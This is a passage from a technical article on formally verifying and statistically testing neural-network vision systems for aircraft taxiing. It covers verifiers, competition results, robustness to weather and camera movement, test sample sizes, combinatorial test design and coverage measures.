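Linear relaxation keeps some of that information. Instead of replacing h₂ with an interval, the software bounds it with a straight line. For differences between −1 and 3, the bent curve of ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two ends:

h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75

Putting this into the score gives

s ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.75

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, where it is 5.5. The score therefore stays above 5, which proves the property.

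If the threshold were 5.8, the line would be too loose, and the software would have to split the problem into two cases. When x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so s is 2x₂, which is at least 6. When x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and s is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 7, so s is above 5.8 in both cases.

| Method | Lowest score it guarantees | Proves s > 5 | Proves s > 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | no | no |
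| Straight lines | 5.5 | yes | no |
| Splitting into cases | 6 | yes | yes |

Splitting is exact, but every neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Forty such neurons could produce about a trillion cases, and the Airbus classifier has roughly 8,000 neurons. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers use branch and bound. They split one neuron, calculate linear bounds for each half, and split again only where the bounds are still too loose.

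### The leading verifiers

α,β-CROWN is an open verifier that runs this procedure on graphics processors. The α stands for adjustable slopes. A neuron like h₂ also needs a line below its curve. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the software tunes the slopes to get the tightest bound on the final score. The β stands for other adjustable numbers, which the software uses to include the conditions of each case, such as "x₁ is at least x₂", in the bounds.

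Marabou, another open verifier, represents a network as linear equations with an either-or condition for each ReLU. It splits a condition into its two cases when it can't solve the problem otherwise. Given enough time, it can prove a property or find a counterexample, but exact verifiers like this are limited to small networks.

Developers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Marabou was not among the 13 tools that year. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. These are some of the results on the 3,373 problems of the main track:

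| Tool | Final score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write Vibecheck in two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then calculates linear bounds without splitting. It still solved 46% of the problems, so engineers can solve many problems before they need a specialist's tool.

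α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, but this doesn't mean that it could verify 94% of what a camera system needs. Almost a third of the problems concern a text classifier with only 30 input numbers. The image networks are mostly small too, and several sets of problems leave out images that are too easy, so the results don't represent ordinary use in either direction.

A better indication comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained specifically to make proofs easier. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two of them, on colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with changes of up to 2/255:

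| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the unaltered image | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Proved right for every allowed change | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| No answer within the time limit | 6.58% | 14.33% |

The narrow network therefore gets between 66.04% and 72.62% of images right under every allowed change, depending on how many of the unanswered cases are safe. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrow network has the higher proven score, but the wide one could be more robust, and finding out would require more computation.

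A proof also depends on the software that produced it. The 94 failures in NeuralSAT's row show that even a leading verifier can give unreliable answers. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues also found that some counterexamples caused an error on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software versions and checked every counterexample in the same environment. They say this makes the results reproducible but can't settle cases right at the boundary. The makers of the taxiway camera would have the same difficulty if they verified the detector on a workstation and then installed it on an aircraft's computer. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

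### Chaining attacks and proofs

No single method is best for every image. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that the leading verifiers complement each other. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN had competitive results in the same category of the 2022 competition, but each solved many problems the other did not.

Airbus' *AIROBAS* is an open library for combining methods in a pipeline. It sorts them by the answers they can give:

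| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The model is not robust | No conclusion |
| Incomplete proof, such as linear bounds | The model is robust | No conclusion |
| Complete proof, such as splitting into cases | A definite answer | Out of time |

The user supplies AIROBAS with images, a model and a property. Each method works only on the images that the previous ones could not decide. AIROBAS comes with attacks from the open library CleverHans and linear bounds from decomon, Airbus' own open library, and users can add other tools.

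Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack runs on 1,000 images for one second each and finds counterexamples for 550. Linear bounds take ten seconds per image and prove the model robust on 300 of the remaining 450. A complete verifier gets an hour for each of the last 150 images. It proves robustness on 60, finds counterexamples for 40 and runs out of time on 50. The model is therefore robust on at least 360 images and at most 410. The run takes a little over six days, compared with almost 42 if the complete verifier had spent an hour on every image.

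The order of the tools affects how much computation the pipeline needs but not the correctness of the result, since a counterexample and a proof for the same image can't both be right. If two tools produce such conflicting results, one of them has a fault, so a pipeline also helps check its own tools. The library's two tutorials cover braking distances and a mathematical test function, so anyone who wants to use it on images has to work out more themselves.

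### The taxiing classifier

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to verify the Airbus prototype. They started with the 1,145 test images that the prototype labelled correctly and checked whether three kinds of change could alter the label. Pixel values in these images run from 0 to 1.

- Noise of size ε lets every pixel change independently by up to ε.
- Brightness of size β adds the same number, between −β and β, to every pixel.
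- Contrast of size γ multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey of 0.2585 by a number between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Marabou only needs to handle noise. For brightness, the researchers added a layer in front of the network with one extra input that feeds into every pixel, and let that input vary. They did the same for contrast, but this required a separate network for each image, because the product of two varying quantities is not linear.

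The researchers also avoided many runs by deducing some answers from others. If a brightness change of up to 0.2 can cause an error, then so can one of up to 0.3, and a proof that no change of up to 0.3 causes an error also covers 0.2. For noise and brightness, Marabou ran 13,231 times, and the researchers deduced the other 59% of the answers. Each run could take up to 22,500 seconds (just over six hours), and each image up to 80 hours. The noise and brightness results exclude 48 images whose analysis ran out of time.

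These are the shares of images for which Marabou proved that the label can't change:

| Size of change | Noise | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.2% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.5 | not tested | 87.3% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | not tested | not tested | 21.0% |

Combining changes makes matters worse. With noise of 0.05 and brightness of 0.5 together, the share falls to 4.7%.

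Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to the other two changes. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce sensor noise but can't control the light outdoors. But the comparison is uneven, because noise of size 0.1 allows 1,024 separate changes and includes every brightness shift of up to 0.1 as a special case, so the noise column has to be lower. Even the smallest noise level is about 13 steps out of 255, more than the 8 steps that auditors mention as a typical limit for attacks. Real sensor noise is also random, so it is very unlikely to form the most harmful pattern. Testers would learn more about how the classifier performs with a noisy camera by adding random noise and counting the errors.

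The proof for large brightness shifts doesn't cover overexposure, because the extra layer adds β to every pixel without capping the result at 1. A pixel of 0.8 that becomes 0.5 brighter ends up at 1.3, a value that no camera can record. In a real overexposed picture, it would stop at 1.

The prototype is also small, and Elboher and colleagues call limited scalability a significant challenge. Airbus will not use this network in its products.

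### Weather and camera movement

The standard objection to this field is that small per-pixel changes don't describe anything that happens outdoors. Fog can lighten a black tyre by 90 brightness steps, far beyond the usual limit of 8. Raising the limit to 90 doesn't help, because the proof would then have to cover countless images unrelated to fog, including some in which the vehicle is no longer visible.

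The brightness and contrast proofs suggest a way around this. Fog changes all the pixels together, and its density is a single number. In fact, the contrast formula already describes fog at a single distance, because the fog formula is the same as

x′ = A + t·(x − A)

This is a contrast change in which the fixed grey is the fog's brightness, A, and the multiplier is t, the share of light that gets through. For a vehicle 200 metres away at 800 metres' visibility, t is 0.47, so one query with a multiplier between 0.47 and 1 would cover every fog density from clear air to the limit of the taxiway camera's domain. Using a single distance is a reasonable approximation in a close crop, because most pixels show the vehicle, and its parts are all about equally far away. Elboher and colleagues used a much darker grey than fog, so their percentages don't apply here, but somebody could repeat their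 method with a lighter grey.

The same trick can handle blur roughly. A tester can blur an image once, then mix the sharp and blurred versions, using a single number to set the proportion. The mixtures only approximate intermediate degrees of blur, so the proof would cover those mixtures, not a lens gradually going out of focus.

Camera movement is harder, because a pixel's value doesn't follow a straight line when the picture turns. As the edge of a white marking passes over it, the value may jump from 30 to 220 and back. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculate how each pixel depends on the camera's position and angle, and enclose the resulting curve between a few straight segments. They use a limit on how steep the curve can be to ensure that it stays between them. For example, if a pixel can change by at most 40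 steps per degree and the software checks it every 0.1 degrees, the value between two checks can't exceed their average by more than 2 steps. A verifier then takes the segments as its input.

The researchers tried this on a small network that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. The network was provably robust to camera shifts of 10 centimetres on 16% of the test images, and to rotations of 1 degree on only 1%. On handwritten digits, the share was 76% for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10. For the traffic-sign networks from the competition, the researchers could not prove robustness on any image, although many of those attempts ran out of time.

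Durand, Gariel and colleagues treat these results as evidence of practical vulnerability. They may be right, since they trained the runway network without any robustness objective. But the segments also enclose some images that no camera movement would produce, so a failed proof doesn't establish that a real movement causes an error. When only one angle varies, testers can check this with little computation by rotating the image in a thousand small steps and running the model on each, and any error they find is one that an actual rotation causes.

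The method assumes a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or painted markings, because a camera that changes position captures different parts of a solid object. The formula for pure rotation, however, holds for any scene. The makers of the taxiway camera could therefore apply the method to images of a truck when the camera turns slightly in its mounting, but not when it moves sideways by 10 centimetres. Earlier work on solid indoor objects used a detailed three-dimensional scan of the scene. The competition problems based on that work cover movements of about 10 micrometres, far less than an aircraft's nose would move on an uneven taxiway.

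When no formula exists, researchers can connect an image generator to the model and verify the two as one network. One set of problems in the competition does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that change the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but if the generator renders wet tarmac badly, the proof may not hold for real wet tarmac. Testers therefore still have to check whether the images are valid.

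### Verifying detectors

The second half of the objection is that real systems use detectors, which are much larger than these classifiers and have a more complicated output. A small change to the image can alter which boxes pass the confidence threshold and which the detector removes as duplicates, so a proof has to cover both steps.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) made a start in *Verification for Object Detection* with a network that locates a single runway. An existing verifier first calculates how far each edge of the predicted box can move under a given amount of noise or a given change in brightness or contrast. Their open program, IBP IoU, then calculates the lowest IoU that the predicted box could have with the annotator's box.

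Their second step has the same problem with intervals as the two-pixel network. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and each edge of the predicted box can be up to 5 pixels off in either direction. The overlap is then at least 90 × 40 = 3,600 pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 110 × 60 = 6,600. Combining these two extremes gives an IoU of

3,600 ÷ (5,000 + 6,600 − 3,600) = 0.45

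which would fail a threshold of 0.5. But the overlap is smallest when the predicted box is too small, and the area is largest when the box is too big. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst IoU always occurs with every edge at one end of its range, so the program only has to compare those few boxes. Here the worst is the smallest box, with an IoU of 3,600 ÷ 5,000 = 0.72, and the proof succeeds.

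The network in this experiment always outputs exactly one box, so it can't miss a runway or report one that isn't there. The experiment used 40 synthetic images of one airport, at 256 by 256 pixels. The noise went up to 0.002, or half a step on the scale of 0 to 255, and the brightness shift up to 0.02, or about 5 steps. The competition includes a detector that proposes many boxes, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to verify is that at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence, which is close to what the taxiway camera needs. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), Kouvaros and colleagues verified networks that find key points on a runway for estimating an aircraft's position.

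*ROSAR* (2024), on finding objects in sonar images, calls the formal verification of detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases and instead uses attacks, which are faster but give no guarantee. In 2026, *LipSSD* describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets. It points to median smoothing, which gives a different kind of guarantee. The software runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each coordinate. This works for detectors of any size, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, so an aircraft would have to run the network many times for every frame.

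The makers of the taxiway camera can therefore attack their detector but can't realistically prove much about it. Attacks are still worth running, especially searches restricted to fog density, brightness and small rotations, because the camera might meet the conditions behind any failure they find. Proofs would be feasible for a small second network that labels the contents of each box, like the Airbus prototype. The makers could prove that it labels a particular fire truck as a vehicle at every fog density within the domain. But the second network receives only what the detector has boxed, so the proof wouldn't cover a truck that the detector misses.

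## How much testing is enough

The makers of the taxiway camera can prove little about their detector, so most of their evidence will come from running it on a limited set of images. Those tests support a safety claim only if they cover the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi. The makers have to decide both which conditions to test and how many tests to run in each, because more tests in some conditions don't make up for a missing one, and a single test reveals little about how often the detector fails in that condition.

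### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the makers want the system to miss a vehicle in no more than one encounter in 10,000, where an encounter is one complete approach to a vehicle in the aircraft's path. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

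(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  ⟹  p ≈ 3/n

After n encounters without a miss, the makers can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a miss rate below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 600 days if their test aircraft recorded 50 encounters a day.

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the makers would then need 47,000 encounters. Systems that are better than the target can also fail the test. A system that misses one vehicle in 20,000 encounters has half the target miss rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. For a system that misses one in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%.

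The bound applies to the average over all conditions. Mist makes up 5% of the taxiing, so about 1,500 of the 30,000 encounters would take place in mist. If none of them produced a miss, the makers could claim only that the miss rate in mist is below one in 500.

The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions sampled in the test. Suppose the true miss rates are one in 100,000 in dry weather, one in 20,000 in rain and one in 1,000 in mist. With 80% dry weather, 15% rain and 5% mist, the overall rate is about one in 15,000, which meets the target. At an airport with 70% dry weather, 15% rain and 15% mist, the same system would miss about one in 6,000, so the earlier test result would no longer apply.

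### Why copies of one photograph count for less

Software can produce 30,000 test images in an afternoon, for example by laying 100 fog patterns over each of 300 photographs. But the formula requires independent tests, and the 100 copies of a photograph aren't independent of each other. If the detector can't recognise a yellow tug with its bonnet open, it will probably miss that tug in most of the copies, and if it recognises the tug easily, most of the copies add nothing new.

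Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number of copies of each photograph, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same photograph. With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 images are worth about 594 independent ones, and a clean result supports a miss rate of one in 200. With ρ = 1, they are worth 300. When no copy fails, there is no way to estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count photographs instead of copies. Even that is generous if 40 of the photographs show the same fire truck on the same afternoon.

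An experiment on a different kind of vision model shows that the failure rate can depend heavily on whether one counts tests or questions. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer typed questions about photographs. Wan and Wang altered the photographs with blur, noise and similar effects, altered the questions with typing errors and similar edits, and combined the two. Each of 1,500 questions came in 441 versions, but only 58% of the 661,500 versions were distinct, partly because some edits left short questions unchanged. Two of the models were Qwen models, and a further analysis covered the questions that each of these answered correctly in every version where only the photograph or only the text was altered. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, which is an average-case error rate, but the worst-case rate was much higher because 26–29% of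 the questions failed in at least one combination.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

Copies of one photograph are still the right material for finding out how reliably the detector handles that photograph. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, describe an open tool that does this without fixing the number of samples in advance. The user chooses a type of change, such as rotation by up to 35 degrees, a tolerated failure rate τ, usually 5%, and an acceptable chance δ that the verdict is wrong. PRoA then works through one image at a time:

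1. It draws a random change from the chosen range, applies it and runs the model.
2. It counts the run as stable if no class's confidence score has moved by more than half the gap between the top two scores on the original image. The label then can't have changed.
3. It calculates the share of stable runs so far and a margin of error ε.
4. It certifies the image if the share minus ε is at least 1 − τ, and rejects it if the share plus ε is below 1 − τ. Otherwise it draws another change.

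Testers who look at the results after every run and stop as soon as they like them will pass bad models more often than their stated confidence allows. PRoA's margin is wide enough to stay valid whenever the sampling stops:

ε = √{ [ 0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ) ÷ 1.8 ] ÷ n }

This flexibility requires many more runs. With τ = 5% and δ = 1/10,000, PRoA needs about 3,800 runs to certify an image on which the model never fails. A tester who committed in advance to 180 runs and saw no failures could make the same claim. For a tolerance of one in 10,000, PRoA would need about a billion runs per image, so it suits tolerances of a few percent but not the failure rates required in aviation.

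Average accuracy can be much higher than the share of images that receive a per-image guarantee. A standard classifier of small photographs was right 76.8% of the time under random rotations of up to 35 degrees. PRoA certified 32.0% of the images, because most of them had some range of angles at which the model became unreliable. An exhaustive search over angles found that the classifier withstood every rotation on 26.9% of the images. On larger photographs and networks, PRoA typically needed 2,400 to 10,000 runs per image, which took 4 to 71 seconds.

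Each certificate covers one image and one distribution of changes to it. Real camera angles aren't evenly distributed between −35 and 35 degrees, and their actual distribution is usually unknown. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a deliberately conservative estimate for when the distribution of changes is unknown. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) seeks guarantees that cover more than single images. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the statistical margin with a guaranteed range. The method divides the possible inputs into regions, finds those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adds up the probability of each kind. If safe regions account for 97% of the probability and unsafe ones for 1%, the model is safe with a probability between 97% and 99%. Someone must still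 supply the distribution of inputs.

### Dividing the domain into cells

Random sampling spends most of its effort on common conditions. To make sure that rare ones get tested as well, engineers divide the operational design domain into cells and check that each has been tried. The makers of the taxiway camera might choose five factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
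|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | over 5 km | 2–5 km | 1.2–2 km | 0.8–1.2 km |
| Sun | overcast | high | low, behind | low, ahead |
| Surface | dry | damp | wet | standing water |
| Lens | clean | dusty | droplets | smeared |
| Vehicle | tug | van | bus | fire truck |

This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. With 500 vehicles in each, the makers would need 512,000 labelled examples.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of levels instead of every complete combination. There are ten pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of levels, so 160 pairs in total. One test contains ten of them, and no set of fewer than 16 tests could therefore cover them all. A set of exactly 16 exists. It is a standard design, which MIT OpenCourseWare lists as L′16, for up to five factors with four levels. One version of it is this:

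| Test | Visibility | Sun | Surface | Lens | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
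| 14 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Whichever two columns the reader picks, all 16 pairs of levels appear. With 500 vehicles per test, the makers need 8,000 examples.

Some combinations may be impossible. If the makers decide that a high, bright sun never occurs with visibility below 1,200 metres, they can't just delete test 14, because it is also the only test of a dusty lens on a wet surface. They need a tool that searches for a new set of tests without the impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 9 of 34 possible test cases cover every valid pair, and lists programs that generate such sets, including ACTS and PICT. The US standards institute NIST runs the ACTS project and publishes ready-made designs in its *Covering Array Tables*. For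 driving software, the open research tool *ComOpT* (2021) proposes whichever new scenario adds the most coverage. It found cases in which Apollo, an open driving system, would hit crossing pedestrians.

The 16 tests cover only a quarter of the possible triples. For example, only test 4 combines a low sun ahead with standing water, and its lens is dusty. If the detector fails under the same sun and water with droplets on the lens, these tests would miss it. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests.

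Engineers accept tests that cover every pair of factors because most faults in ordinary software involve few factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Neural networks may not follow that pattern. In Wan and Wang's experiment, sets of 25 tests that covered every pair found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65–68% in the same number of tests, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that networks are brittle, so a detector that handles one scene in a cell can fail on a very similar one.

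Collecting images for rare cells is often the hardest part. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) turns each cell into a written prompt for an image generator and uses combinatorial testing to limit the number of prompts. The resulting images need the same checks as any other generated test images.

### Coverage of a larger domain

European aviation guidance calls for tests that cover the whole domain, but doesn't specify how to demonstrate that coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which engineers first merge related factors, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out which factors depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, divide what remains into cells, and compare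 the cells with the tests already run.

Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. It uses no camera, and five numbers describe its situation:

| Quantity | Cells |
|---|---|
| Height difference to the other aircraft | 100 |
| Own climb or descent rate | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb or descent rate | 32 |
| Seconds until the aircraft are closest | 60 |
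| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 |

Multiplied together, these give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers kept the other aircraft in level flight and left out the previous advice, which reduced the number to 192,000. Then they used the physics of the encounter. An aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and the system counts a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a near-collision. With t seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the height difference is below

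100 + (3,200 ÷ 60) × t feet

At ten seconds, the limit is 633 feet. Removing everything above the limit, along with encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations.

Next they checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Those simulations were not designed to cover the domain, but the result shows how little a large number of data points can reveal about coverage. The procedure also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

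Stefani and colleagues say their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. That is fair for the height limit, which rests on physics, but not for the much larger cut from 55 million to 192,000, which came from leaving things out. Even covering all 76,416 cells would include no encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, since bad advice could turn them back towards each other.

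A cell counts as covered once one data point falls into it, even if the network gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Covering the cells also doesn't make the data typical of real operation. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the same group compares test data with the distribution that engineers expect, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

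D = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

P(x) is the expected share of condition x, and Q(x) is its share in the test data. D is zero if the two match, and the researchers suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure. For the height difference, the data filled about 90% of the cells but clustered around zero, and D was 1.04. The same data counted as good under a different measure, Cramér's V. Experts assumed the expected distribution, so whether the data pass depends on their judgement as well as on the choice of measure.

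If the makers of the taxiway camera tested equally in dry weather, rain and mist, D would be 0.49, and they would fail such a check or come very close to failing. They have good reason to test that way, because it gives them far more evidence about mist. They only have to weight the results by 80% for dry weather, 15% for rain and 5% for mist before they quote an overall miss rate. The results of the 16 tests also need weighting. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) notes that selecting images by pairs gives a set that is complete for the chosen cells but not representative.

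### Predicting combinations instead of running them

Another way to save effort is to run the simple tests and predict the results of the rest. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) does this for combined alterations. For example, contrast, scale and blur, each with five severity levels plus "none", give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three alterations. The paper's tool, TestifAI, runs the other 91 and predicts the results of the 125.

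TestifAI predicts how a model will perform under combined alterations by training a random forest, a statistical model made up of many decision trees, on the results for single alterations and pairs. Multiplying the results for single alterations would be enough if the alterations acted independently, but blur may do more harm in a low-contrast picture than in a sharp one. With multiplication, a model that keeps 90% of its answers right under one alteration, 80% under another and 70% under a third would have a predicted score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. TestifAI also stops a test early once further batches of 100 images hardly change the score.

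TestifAI was tested on handwritten digits, small photographs, German traffic signs, objects in driving scenes and pairs of written questions, with all 216 combinations of alterations run for each to check its predictions. More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones, and the average error over larger groups of combinations was below 7%. Skipping the three-way tests saved 58% of the model runs, and stopping early raised the saving to as much as 83%. The saving grows with the number of alterations. With four, TestifAI has to run only 171 of 1,296 combinations.

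An error of 0.1 is large for a safety requirement. If the makers of the taxiway camera need a recall of 0.80 and the tool predicts 0.85, the true value could be 0.75. The direction of the error also matters, but the paper is inconsistent about it. It defines the error as the predicted score minus the true score, then calls positive errors pessimistic, although a prediction above the true score is optimistic. Anyone who relies on the tool should check the direction on their own data. Arif and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong if a problem arises only when three alterations coincide, and suggest running a modest number of three-way tests where testers suspect this.

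These results are consistent with Wan and Wang's finding that combinations expose failures in more than a quarter of questions that had passed every simpler test, because TestifAI predicts average scores and those failures barely moved the average. The makers could use TestifAI to find which mixtures of fog, blur and low light need attention, but not which vehicles the detector will miss.

### Neuron coverage

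All the methods so far describe the outside world. Some researchers have looked inside the network instead, borrowing an idea from ordinary software testing. Software testers record which lines of code their tests have run, but that record is useless for a neural network because almost any image runs practically every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The hope was that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour, as unexecuted lines do. For three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons.

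Many refinements followed. One divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Others use combinations of neurons.

Neuron coverage, the basic measure, can reach 100% after very little testing. In the two-pixel network from the explanation of proofs, the single test image activates both hidden neurons, so coverage is complete even though no other image has been tested. Similarly, a neuron that responds to wheels will be active for a truck in sunshine, but that doesn't show how the network will handle a truck in mist.

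Most experiments on coverage have been discouraging. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) cite work in which raising neuron coverage led to less natural images and sometimes to fewer detected faults.

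They also examined a newer measure, Neural Coverage, which tracks how widely neuron values spread and vary together. Adding tests can lower the score. If two images give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two images with values of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the images. Shuffling the same test set changed the score by up to 10.4%.

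Kim and colleagues still defend the general idea of coverage. They point out that a test set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults while leaving ordinary operation untested, so coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. They still want researchers to compare coverage measures by how well they expose faults, but on a wide variety of faults, ideally real ones. Most evaluations so far have counted only adversarial examples, which leaves ordinary mistakes largely unexamined. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) offer another argument for coverage in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed that gradient-based attacks find more defects than coverage-driven methods. But retraining a network against such attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches apparently find different problems.

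Some results are positive. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that activated more of certain critical neurons failed more often. But the method had selected those neurons as likely causes of faults, so this is evidence for targeted testing, not for activating as many neurons as possible.

None of this yet helps justify a safety claim. If a system with 95% neuron coverage could have many undetected faults or few, the percentage can't support a claim about how many remain. The makers of the taxiway camera could use neuron coverage to pick unusual images for labelling, but they shouldn't cite the percentage in their safety argument.

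### Conditions nobody listed

Every method that tests listed conditions is limited by what the list includes. The table of five factors leaves out steam from de-icing, a vehicle towing a second aircraft, and the reflection of a truck in a terminal window. A system could score perfectly on all 1,024 cells and still fail in each of these situations. Random sampling doesn't need a list, but it will rarely include something that happens once a year. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

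Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz describe VITRO, an older tool set for testing computer vision. Its developers used a hazard analysis method called HAZOP to brainstorm systematically how light sources, the air, objects and the camera itself could cause trouble, and compiled a catalogue of more than 1,000 entries. Testers select the entries that apply to their system and generate scenes for them. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) objects that nobody had rigorously evaluated how well such test sets find faults. Even so, a catalogue can alert engineers to conditions they would not have thought of.

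Developers can also check the list against real footage. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated vehicles. One measures how much of the operational design domain the recorded data cover. The other measures how much of the recorded data the list of scenarios covers, which can reveal gaps in the list. The makers of the taxiway camera could film ordinary taxiing at their 20 airports and have reviewers note anything outside the five factors that might affect the detector.

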